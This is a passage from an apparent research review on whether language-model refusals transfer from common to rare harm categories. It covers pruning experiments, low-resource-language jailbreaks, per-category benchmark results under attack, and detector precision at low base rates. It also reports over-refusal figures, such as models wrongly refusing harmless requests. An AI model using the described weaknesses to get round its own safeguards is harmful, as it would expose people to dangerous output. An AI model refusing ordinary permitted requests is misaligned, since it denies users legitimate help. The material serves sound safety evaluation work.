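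The study could not show whether refusal carries over from common harms to rare ones. The researchers kept a pair of harmful and harmless prompts only if the model refused the first and answered the second, which excluded every request where the safeguard had already failed. They also did not measure how often the categories appear in training text. Weapons appear only as subcategories of illegal activity and physical harm, so a category's average could hide a weak safeguard for one kind of weapon.

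### Pruning one harm category and testing others

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, tested transfer between categories by changing the models themselves. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers and set them to zero, which is called pruning. To find them, they gave every weight *w* a score:

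score = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

*L* is the model's error in predicting a harmful answer, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how quickly that error changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes the error by approximately the negative of the score, so a large negative score means the model would become worse at writing the harmful answer without that weight. The researchers kept any weight that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed about 0.0005% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

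Researchers tested transfer between five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. For each pair, they chose the weights using prompts from one category, excluding prompts that fit both, then tested the model only on the second. Harmful output fell substantially in nearly every pair. Weights selected using malware prompts, for example, also mattered for hate speech and adult content. The sets of weights for different harm categories overlapped much more with each other than with the set for trivia questions.

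The experiments that selected weights using all categories together show more clearly how much pruning can remove. The researchers disabled refusal first, so that more refusals could not explain the results. They gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how willing and specific it was, and allowed accuracy on trivia questions to fall by at most 5 percentage points. Within that limit, pruning lowered the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

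This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard built from some harms can protect against others. But it concerns a model's ability to write harmful answers, not its tendency to refuse, and the two depend on largely different weights. A pruned model could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. It also kept much of the knowledge behind harmful answers, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored its ability to write them.

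The result may not carry over as well to technical hazards. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. An answer about making a rare toxin might consist mostly of ordinary chemistry, and so could depend less on the weights that help a model write abuse or malware. None of the five categories covered chemical or biological weapons. The researchers also needed at least 50 prompts from a category to choose weights without damaging the model, so the method is hard to use for categories with few examples.

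Safety training seems to create much of this shared structure. Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3-7B at different stages of its training, again with refusal disabled, and allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to 10 points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The reduction was 39.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. Harmful and ordinary abilities were also more clearly separated in larger models. A category that safety training hardly covers might not become part of the shared structure, though this experiment did not vary the coverage of individual categories.

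A safeguard that extends to other harms can also extend to harmless requests. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of them, but it apologised first in 73% of cases.

Refusal was concentrated in a small part of each model. Pruning refusal-related weights in just five to seven neighbouring layers, out of 32 to 64, disabled refusal about as thoroughly as pruning them throughout the model. This fits the idea that all harm categories use the same refusal mechanism. It also supports the objection that a single attack could disable refusal for every category.

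### Low-resource languages

Low-resource languages, which have little training text, offer a useful comparison with rare harms. Translating a request into one of them preserves its meaning but uses words the model has seen less often in both pretraining and safety training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) was an early demonstration that safeguards can be weaker in these languages.

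Orgad and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models. They translated harmful requests into nine languages, divided into three equal groups by how much text is available. The high-resource group includes Chinese and Italian, the medium-resource group Korean and Arabic, and the low-resource group Swahili and Bengali. The table gives the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after pruning with English prompts.

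| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.004 | 0.062 → 0.004 | 0.105 → 0.006 | 0.107 → 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.050 → 0.010 | 0.056 → 0.009 | 0.077 → 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.013 | 0.052 → 0.012 | 0.056 → 0.013 | 0.081 → 0.026 |

Before pruning, Llama's harmfulness score was four times as high in low-resource languages (those with less training text) as in English. Both Qwen models scored highest in English, followed by the low-resource languages. Pruning with English prompts reduced harmfulness in every language. In low-resource languages, harmfulness fell by 93% in Llama and 81% in the smaller Qwen model. The protection carried over less completely in the larger Qwen model, where harmfulness fell by 86% in English but 68% in low-resource languages.

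Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on a much larger scale. They turned 200 harmful English requests into variants in 60 languages, changing some details and phrasings. The table shows the share of requests that received unsafe answers, for the English originals and for four of the languages. Text is abundant in French and German but far scarcer in Hausa and Yoruba, which are spoken mainly in West Africa.

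| Model | Original English | French | German | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
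| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 15.5% |

All eight models gave more unsafe answers in Hausa and Yoruba than in French and German, but the gap between the two pairs' averages ranged from under one percentage point to about 16. Scarce training text therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large weakness, and it isn't the only cause of weakness. Olmo gave unsafe answers 24.4% of the time in Greek, more often than in either African language, and Llama did so 14.5% of the time in Japanese but only 1.2% in Hungarian.

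Apertus-v1.5-8B wrongly refused 36.0% of harmless requests in German, 3.1% in Yoruba and none in Hausa, but it gave more unsafe answers in the two African languages than in German. The model seems to be less likely to refuse requests of any kind in those languages. If it were mainly confusing harmful requests with harmless ones, both kinds of error should rise. A rare hazard could also make the model less likely to refuse if the model does not connect it with harm at all.

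Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced general terms with local ones, such as the names of organisations or historical events from the country concerned. Many of these names must be less common in training text than the general terms, so this is a rough test of whether unfamiliar details weaken refusals. They did not for most models. With local names, the share of unsafe answers fell in five of seven models on this set of requests and in six of seven on a second set. When the rest of the wording was kept the same, the local and general versions drew unsafe answers about equally often, though usually on different requests. Of the failures that only one version produced, about 45% came from the local version. The researchers did not count how often each name appears in text, and some names may have made the request sound more dangerous.

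Refusal probably carries over more easily to a new language than to a rare hazard. A model asked about fraud in Yoruba has already learned about fraud from English and many other languages, so it only has to connect the new words to that concept. With an obscure weapon, the model may have learned little about the concept itself. A model that writes Yoruba badly may also give unsafe answers that are of little use to anyone, in which case the measured weakness overstates the danger.

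### Adding safety training and withholding languages

To see whether more data closes the gap, Neuwinger and colleagues built a training set from 2,000 harmful English requests, which they expanded into 44 languages, and added harmless requests with nearly the same wording. They fine-tuned models on example answers, then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers, averaged across languages, to the 200 requests from the first test. The training data excluded those 200 requests.

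| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The models improved a lot wherever they had started out weak. Olmo also wrongly refused many more requests, although the counts of wrong refusals may be too high for every model, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests were harmless. The models also lost some ability in mathematics after training. Llama's score on a standard set of school problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

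The training set left out 16 of the 60 languages, including Hausa, Zulu and Welsh. Safety in these languages improved almost as much as in the languages it included. A model can therefore learn to refuse from examples in some languages and also refuse in others, even when it has little text in those languages.

### Withholding a harm category

The equivalent test for harm categories would leave one category out of refusal or circuit-breaker training and compare it with the categories that stayed in. *Safety for Whom?* did something close to the reverse by training on harmful political prompts alone, which reduced unsafe answers on broader benchmarks. That shows some transfer, but an average over broad benchmarks can't show whether the rarest categories benefited.

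The multilingual training set happens to leave out chemical and biological misuse almost entirely. Neuwinger and colleagues took the training requests from the same source as 500 test requests, only one of which concerned such misuse. If the training requests have the same make-up, only about four of the 2,000 concern it. The separate set of 200 requests contains 28 on chemical and biological subjects, so it could show whether training on other harms protects this category.

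The overall results are not enough to tell whether refusal carried over to the chemical and biological requests. Before the extra training, Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of these requests, averaged over languages. They make up 14% of the set, so they contributed about 1.0 percentage point to the model's overall rate of unsafe answers. After training, the overall rate was 1.4%, so the whole improvement could have come from the other categories. That is unlikely given how widely the training helped, but ruling it out would require separate figures for each category after training.

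Neuwinger and colleagues give rates by category for seven of the models before any extra training. The table shows the average, lowest and highest rates across these models.

| Harm category | Original requests | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 10.6% | 0.4% | 25.1% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 9.7% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 28 | 6.7% | 0.2% | 18.2% |
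| Other illegal activity | 58 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Other harm | 21 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

Safeguards were weakest on average for misinformation and cybercrime, both familiar subjects online, and third weakest for chemical and biological requests. These rates combine each category's original weakness with the effect of translation, so they don't show which category translation weakened most.

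Which category was weaker also varied between models. Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 11.6% of misinformation requests and 1.3% of chemical and biological ones, while Apertus-70B did so for 11.6% and 18.2%. If scarce text about chemical and biological weapons were the main cause, both models should have been relatively weak in that category. The contrast would be easier to explain if the two developers had devoted different amounts of safety training to it.

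Across the 500 test requests, a category's size was a poor guide to how well the models handled it. Erotic content was the largest category, with 112 requests and an average unsafe rate of 1.8%. Among the small categories, misuse of computer code had nine requests and a rate of 10.6%, while crimes involving animals had ten and a rate of 1.1%. With so few original requests, a small category's rate depends heavily on which ones the dataset includes, even though the researchers turned each into hundreds of translated variants.

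## Benchmark results by harm category

Several safety benchmarks report results separately for each harm category, and they mostly do not show weaker safeguards for unusual hazards. Models tend to refuse plain requests about weapons more reliably than plain requests about everyday harms, and under attack, safeguards for both fail at similar rates. Some of the weakest results concern drugs and medicine, which people often write about. However, none of these benchmarks measured how rare its categories are, and the way researchers selected the prompts may have hidden some differences and exaggerated others.

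### Weapons and everyday harms

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three were small and five were larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They used 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, so each hazard's rate for plain requests is based on 192 answers across the eight models. They then applied 11 known jailbreak methods to the same prompts. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

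| Hazard | Unsafe answers out of 192, plain requests | Unsafe rate, plain requests | Unsafe rate under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
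| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 234 of 2,112 | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Under attack, models gave unsafe answers to 17.85% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, slightly below the average of 18.65% and sixth of the 11 hazards. Weapons had the second-largest resilience gap because the unsafe rate for plain requests was so low, so the gap is weak evidence that these safeguards are unusually fragile. Across all the hazards, the correlation between the plain rate and the gap is −0.91, partly because the gap is calculated from the plain rate. The attacked rates also differ by only about eight points, so a hazard's gap depends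 mostly on its plain rate.

Maple and colleagues explain the pattern in much the same way. A jailbreak presents the request in a form that the model doesn't recognise, so refusals can fall furthest for the hazards that models normally refuse most often. This fits the evidence that refusals of different harms share a mechanism, which one attack can disable for all of them. If models also found weapons requests especially hard to recognise, one would expect an above-average failure rate for weapons under attack, though developers' extra work on weapons may have made up for such a weakness. The largest gap was for violent crimes, which are a common subject.

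The rates for plain requests are imprecise. If all 192 answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.5% to 4.5% for violent crimes, 1.8% to 7.3% for weapons and 15.2% to 26.6% for sexual content. But eight models answered each prompt, and a badly chosen prompt can mislead several of them. All seven unsafe answers about weapons could even have come from the same prompt. The usual correction is

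effective number of answers = 192 / (1 + 7*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between different models' answers to the same prompt. If *ρ* were 0.2, the 192 answers would be worth only 80 independent ones, and the intervals would widen to 1.2% to 10.3% for weapons and 12.9% to 30.4% for sexual content. These still don't overlap, so the models very probably did handle plain weapons requests better. The difference between weapons and violent crimes could easily be chance.

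The averages also combine very different models. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean of about −0.5 for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The weapons gap may therefore exist mainly in small models, but this can't be checked because Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by hazard, as they could not yet give reliable margins of error. If the larger models had no weapons gap, the small ones would need an average gap of about 38 points to produce the overall figure.

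The choice of prompts probably made the categories look more alike than they are. The researchers ran about 12,000 candidate prompts through 12 models and kept those that drew unsafe answers from at least two. They preferred prompts that most models had handled safely, and two people chose the final 24 for each hazard. In a well-protected category, few prompts pass the first step, and those that do are unusually difficult. The difference between weapons and sexual content might therefore be larger on typical requests than the table shows.

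Errors by the automated judge are harder to correct for. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A measured rate combines both kinds of error:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The 37.9% false-alarm rate can't apply throughout the benchmark, because every measured rate would then be at least 37.9%, and every rate in the table is below 23%. The answers in the check must therefore have been harder to judge than most. For plain requests about violent crimes, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 1.6%, because the judge flagged only 1.56% of the answers. Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so the rate was probably higher under attack. If it were 10%, for example, the true unsafe rate for violent crimes under attack would be about 9%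 instead of 16.67%, and roughly half of the reported gap would be judge error. The order of the hazards under attack would stay the same, unless the judge makes more mistakes on some hazards than on others.

### National-security hazards

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) focuses on threats to national security and public safety. Experienced testers wrote 500 adversarial prompts in three domains: political violence and terrorism, criminal and financial activities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. For each prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular harmful content. Three language models answer each question, and the risk score is the percentage of questions to which at least two answer "yes", not the percentage of responses that are unsafe.

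The table shows some of the 26 models tested. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Political violence and terrorism | Criminal and financial activities | CBRNE weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.24 | 43.92 | 15.14 |
| o3 | 16.99 | 20.44 | 13.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.69 | 60.49 | 57.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version) | 59.04 | 72.21 | 65.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.93 | 43.10 | 51.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.65 | 61.42 | 61.83 |
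| DeepSeek R1 | 77.98 | 78.86 | 77.24 |
| Average of all 26 models | 39.8 | 45.4 | 41.0 |

The averages for the three domains differ by less than six points, but the gaps are much larger for some developers' models. All seven Claude models and all four of OpenAI's reasoning models were safer on CBRNE weapons than on criminal and financial activities. Claude Opus 4 scored 29 points lower on CBRNE weapons, where a lower score is safer. All four Llama models did worst on CBRNE weapons, as did Qwen 2.5 and Mixtral, though by small margins.

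Text frequency probably does not explain these contrasts, because developers train their models on similar web text. Differences in developer effort are a more likely explanation. For example, a dedicated weapons classifier could produce Claude Opus 4's result, although Knight and colleagues did not investigate the cause. General caution about the subject is a less likely reason, because each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and Claude Opus 4 refused only 2.55% of those about CBRNE weapons, compared with 11.67% for o3 and 27.78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

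The CBRNE domain is also a poor proxy for rare hazards, because 65 of its 180 prompts concern explosives, a common subject. The subcategories are more informative. Knight and colleagues found that most models had particular trouble with biological prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.16 on them, 5 to 11 points above its CBRNE average, depending on which of the two tested versions received that score. This is the closest any result in these benchmarks comes to showing a weakness for a rare hazard. But biology overlaps heavily with legitimate research, and there were only 30 biological prompts. If scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of 30 would have a standard error of about 7 points.

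Some subcategories are even smaller. Illegal weapons has only nine prompts, so one fully successful attack could have raised o3's low score of 3.57 by as much as 11 points.

The testers' method may have hidden differences between categories. They kept changing each prompt until it got past one of the models they were testing. A well-protected category may have taken many more attempts, but the score counts only the finished prompts. *FORTRESS* also has no plainly worded versions of the harmful requests, so it can't be used to measure a resilience gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may no longer describe the strongest systems.

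### Drugs, medicine and other sciences

In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared six scientific domains, with 500 harmful prompts in each. They took hazardous terms from regulations and official standards, such as those for controlled drugs and for flammable or unstable chemicals. A language model then wrote requests that used these terms but would look innocent to a non-expert. These prompts are well suited to testing the hypothesis because the technical term is often the only sign of danger.

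The table shows how often models violated the benchmark's safety policy. The second column shows how many earlier benchmarks, out of the five Jiang and colleagues list for comparison, specifically covered each domain.

| Domain | Earlier benchmarks covering it | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Average of 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 0 | 41.8% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Medicine | 1 | 33.2% | 25.6% | 55.5% |
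| Psychology | 0 | 14.2% | 13.4% | 45.7% |
| Biology | 3 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 45.7% |
| Physics | 1 | 10.4% | 11.0% | 44.1% |
| Chemistry | 3 | 12.2% | 12.8% | 41.7% |

Both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did worst on pharmacology, second worst on medicine and best on physics. Pharmacology had the highest violation rate for 24 of the 26 models. Each domain had 500 prompts, which gives GPT-5's pharmacology result a margin of error of about four points either way, so sampling error can't explain the model's 31-point gap between pharmacology and physics.

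Jiang and colleagues suggest that safeguards are weaker in domains that earlier benchmarks covered less. Pharmacology fits this explanation, but the other domains don't fit well. None of the listed benchmarks covered psychology and three covered biology, yet the two domains have the same average violation rate. Only one benchmark covered medicine and only one covered physics, but GPT-5's violation rate was more than three times as high in medicine as in physics. However, published benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how often a domain appears in safety training, because developers also use private data.

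Rarity in text seems to be an even worse explanation. Drugs and diseases are common topics in newspapers, health websites and internet forums, while handling radioactive material is presumably a much less common one. If models mainly failed on subjects with little training text, physics should be one of the weaker domains. However, Jiang and colleagues did not count how often the terms appear in text, and a common subject like drugs can still include many obscure names.

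Overlap with harmless requests accounts for the two weakest domains. People have many legitimate reasons to ask about doses, side effects and how drugs work, so a model that refused too readily would be of little use to patients or doctors. Psychology doesn't fit this explanation well, because people also often discuss mental health with chatbots, yet GPT-5 did fairly well there. Severity could also play a part, since developers probably worry more about explosives, the subject of the chemistry prompts, than about controlled drugs. The benchmark can't separate severity from overlap, because controlled drugs are both less catastrophic than explosives and closer to what people ordinarily ask about.

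The type of request may matter as well as the subject. GPT-4.1 classified 37.1% of the prompts as requests to write harmful material and 24.1% as requests for instructions. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a later science benchmark, quotes a *SoSBENCH* prompt that asks for a guide promoting home remedies for pinta, a tropical skin disease. A model that complies is spreading medical misinformation, not helping someone build a weapon. In the multilingual tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, safeguards were weakest against misinformation. If some domains contain more prompts of this kind, their violation rates may mostly reflect that weakness.

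### How the prompts were filtered

Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) gave an unsafe answer to it. They reasoned that if small models never gave harmful answers about a term, stronger models would probably also refuse or lack the knowledge to answer. This filter raises the overall violation rates because it removes prompts that even weak safeguards can handle.

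The filter also makes the benchmark less useful for studying rarity. Small models are most likely to lack information about the rarest substances and organisms, so the filter tends to remove the hazards that the hypothesis is mainly about. If small models refuse most requests in one domain, only its most difficult prompts remain. This would make the domains look more alike, as in the MLCommons benchmark.

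Jailbreaks reduced the differences between domains much further. In a smaller test with 50 prompts per domain, GPT-4.1 violated the policy on 14% of plain chemistry prompts and 80% of plain pharmacology prompts. Under the strongest attack, the rates were 92% and 98%. The resilience gap was 78 points for chemistry and 18 for pharmacology, even though chemistry remained slightly safer. As with weapons in the MLCommons results, chemistry's large gap mainly reflects its low starting rate. Because nearly every answer under the strongest attack was unsafe, this test also has little power to detect any remaining difference between domains.

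The three weaker attacks that Jiang and colleagues tried affected some models much more than others. Each raised the overall violation rate of Llama 4 Maverick from 28% to at least 80%, while o4-mini's rate, which started at 23%, was between 19% and 30% under the same attacks. So an attack that defeats one model's safeguards in every domain may have little effect on another's.

Jiang and colleagues also tested six models with specialised scientific training, and more text about a subject did not seem to lead to better refusals. BioMistral, which had extra training on biomedical text, violated the policy on 90.2% of biology prompts and 91.5% of all prompts. ChemDFM's violation rate was lowest on chemistry (45.4%), but general models also had their lowest average rate there. This is only a rough test of the effect of text, because specialised training can weaken earlier safety training, and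 some of the models may have had little to begin with.

### What counts as an unsafe answer

A category's failure rate depends heavily on how researchers define failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same kinds of attack in several ways on three small models. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when they counted every answer that lacked a standard refusal phrase, but in only 4 of 150 when a language model judged whether the answer was also specific and convincing. Of 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 merely restated the request. If models misunderstand technical requests more often than everyday ones, checking only for refusal phrases could make technical categories look less safe than they are.

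The number of answers matters too. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing an unsafe answer, the probability of at least one in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

With *p* = 1.56%, the MLCommons rate for plain requests about violent crimes, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 50 attempts is about 54%. Real requests vary, and a model might never answer some of them. But Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, and by the stricter measure it gave at least one unsafe answer to half of them, compared with none when it answered each request once. Categories whose rates differ greatly on a first attempt may therefore differ much less after repeated attempts.

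The benchmarks also define failure differently. *SoSBENCH* treats any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, and it counts a model's visible reasoning as part of the answer. *FORTRESS* gives partial scores. The MLCommons benchmark also counts an answer as a failure if it merely treats a harmful act as acceptable. So one can't compare results for weapons in one benchmark with results for drugs in another.

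*SciHazard* shows how much the choice of measure can matter for newer models. Li and colleagues wrote 2,400 harmful questions and 600 harmless ones across 12 disciplines, from chemistry and biology to economics and law. They score each answer by

harm score = severity × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5 and depends only on the question. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. *E* measures whether someone could carry out what the answer describes, and *N* measures how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. Both run from 1 to 4.

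| Model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Average harm score when it answers | Average harm score over all harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.372 | 0.597 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.424 | 0.632 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.947 | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.329 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.783 | 1.440 |

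o3 refused more than four times as many harmful questions as GPT-5.4, but its answers were nearly twice as harmful when it did respond. The overall average favours o3. That average depends on a debatable feature of the formula, however, because even a useless answer gets the minimum ratings of *E* = 1 and *N* = 1, and therefore a quarter of the severity score. GPT-5.4's average ratings were 1.455 and 1.354, so roughly 70% of its harm score comes from this minimum. OpenAI's newer training rewards safe partial answers, which may be why GPT-5.4 often responds without giving much away.

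Harm categories could differ in the same way. A model might refuse nearly all questions about nerve agents but fully answer the few it doesn't refuse, while often giving general advice about fraud. Fraud would then have the higher failure rate, even if the nerve agent answers were much more dangerous. *SciHazard* would be well suited to checking this, but Li and colleagues report only scores pooled across the 12 disciplines.

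Even experts find it hard to score an answer's overall harm. Li and colleagues had three specialists rate each of 173 answers, and agreement on overall harm was only moderate, at 0.568 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.811) and how much new information the answer gave (0.768). The specialists needed almost an hour and a half per answer, so researchers usually rely on automated judges. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5, which agreed with human labels 85% of the time, so a difference of a few points between domains may reflect the judge's errors more than differences in the safeguards.

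### Ignorance and wrong answers

Some answers are safe only because the model lacks the knowledge to give a harmful one, which is most likely for rare hazards. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the terms in the prompts. In most cases where a model had responded safely, it answered yes, so the researchers concluded that most safe responses came from safety training and only a few from lack of knowledge. But a model's report of its own knowledge may be wrong, and a model that can answer a harmless question about a substance may still be unable to help someone misuse it.

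They also tested models after unlearning. Unlearning hazardous knowledge, including biology and chemistry, lowered Mixtral's violation rate for biology from 79.2% to 57.2%. The rate for chemistry only fell from 67.0% to 65.8%, and the rates for pharmacology, physics and psychology rose slightly. In Zephyr, a smaller model, the rate for biology fell by only six points. Losing knowledge can therefore make a model look safer in a category even if it refuses no more often, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

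Ignorance can bias a model's unsafe rate downward if the model declines to answer, or upward if it gives a confident but wrong answer. When Li and colleagues altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work, the scores from two simple automated judges hardly changed. A model that knows little about a rare hazard might therefore get a high unsafe rate for instructions that would fail.

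Search tools can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. In *SciHazard*, Gemini's research agent, which searches the web, had an average harm score of 3.010 when it answered, compared with 2.329 for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the agent. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent found hazardous information that the model lacked. For OpenAI's o3, the main change was in the refusal rate, which fell from 82.2% to 45.0% in the research version.

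### Testing rarity directly

None of these benchmarks reports how often its categories appear in training text, safety training or user requests. For models with public training data, researchers could estimate the frequency in text by counting hazardous terms, much as Merullo and colleagues counted facts. Only developers have the data for the other two. For now, labeling categories as rare or common is largely guesswork. The labels are also too coarse, since a category such as chemistry includes both famous explosives and little-known compounds.

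A better test would compare common and rare terms within the same category. *SoSBENCH* contains suitable material, because Jiang and colleagues collected several names for each chemical, including abbreviations, trade names and formulas. "TNT" is far more common in text than the full systematic name, but both refer to the same explosive, so only the familiarity of the name changes, not the severity or the legitimate uses. GPT-4.1 classified 28.0% of the prompts as ones a general reader could understand and 9.8% as requiring specialist knowledge just to recognise their topic. Jiang and colleagues did not report violation rates separately for these groups.

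If refusals became less reliable as a hazard's names became rarer, and the model could answer equally well under either name, this would be good evidence that text frequency matters. But it would only show that models have trouble with unfamiliar words. To test a hazard that is obscure under every name, researchers would need to run a separate comparison with a well-known hazard of similar severity and overlap.

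Such a test would need more prompts than most categories have. Researchers would need about 680 independent prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe rates of 10% and 15%. *SoSBENCH* has 500 per domain, *FORTRESS* has 30 on biological weapons, and the MLCommons benchmark has 24 on all indiscriminate weapons combined.

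## Detecting requests that almost never occur

Even a detector built on a perfect representation of a hazard has trouble when requests about that hazard almost never occur. Nearly everything it checks is harmless, so its occasional false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. Developers also have few real cases for training and testing. They have found partial solutions to both problems.

### Why most flags can be wrong

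Suppose that users send 10 million requests, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Researchers call the share of flags that are right the precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the formula

precision = *Rr* / (*Rr* + *F*(1 − *r*))

where *R* is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, *F* is its false-alarm rate and *r* is the base rate, or the share of all requests that are harmful.

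| Base rate | Harmful requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, about half of the flags are correct, but if one in a million is harmful, only about one flag in a thousand is correct at the same false-alarm rate. The developer would have to cut that rate a thousandfold to make half of the flags correct again.

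The detector catches 95% of harmful requests in every row, so a low base rate doesn't by itself cause more misses. It causes them indirectly, when a developer reduces false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents an open classifier for reviewing chatbot logs, which caught 88.6% of harmful requests when it could flag 10% of safe ones, but 78.6% when the limit was 5%. Stricter limits can lead to many more misses. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful text at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the classifier reasoned before answering, it caught only 13.8% at that rate, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

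The AUROC, a common summary score for detectors, doesn't show how many alerts will be false when harmful requests are rare. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

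The consequences of low precision depend on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks the answer, the detector in the example inconveniences one user in a thousand, which a company might accept in order to stop nine or ten extremely dangerous requests. If employees review every flag, they must read about a thousand harmless conversations for each harmful one.

### Testing with few real examples

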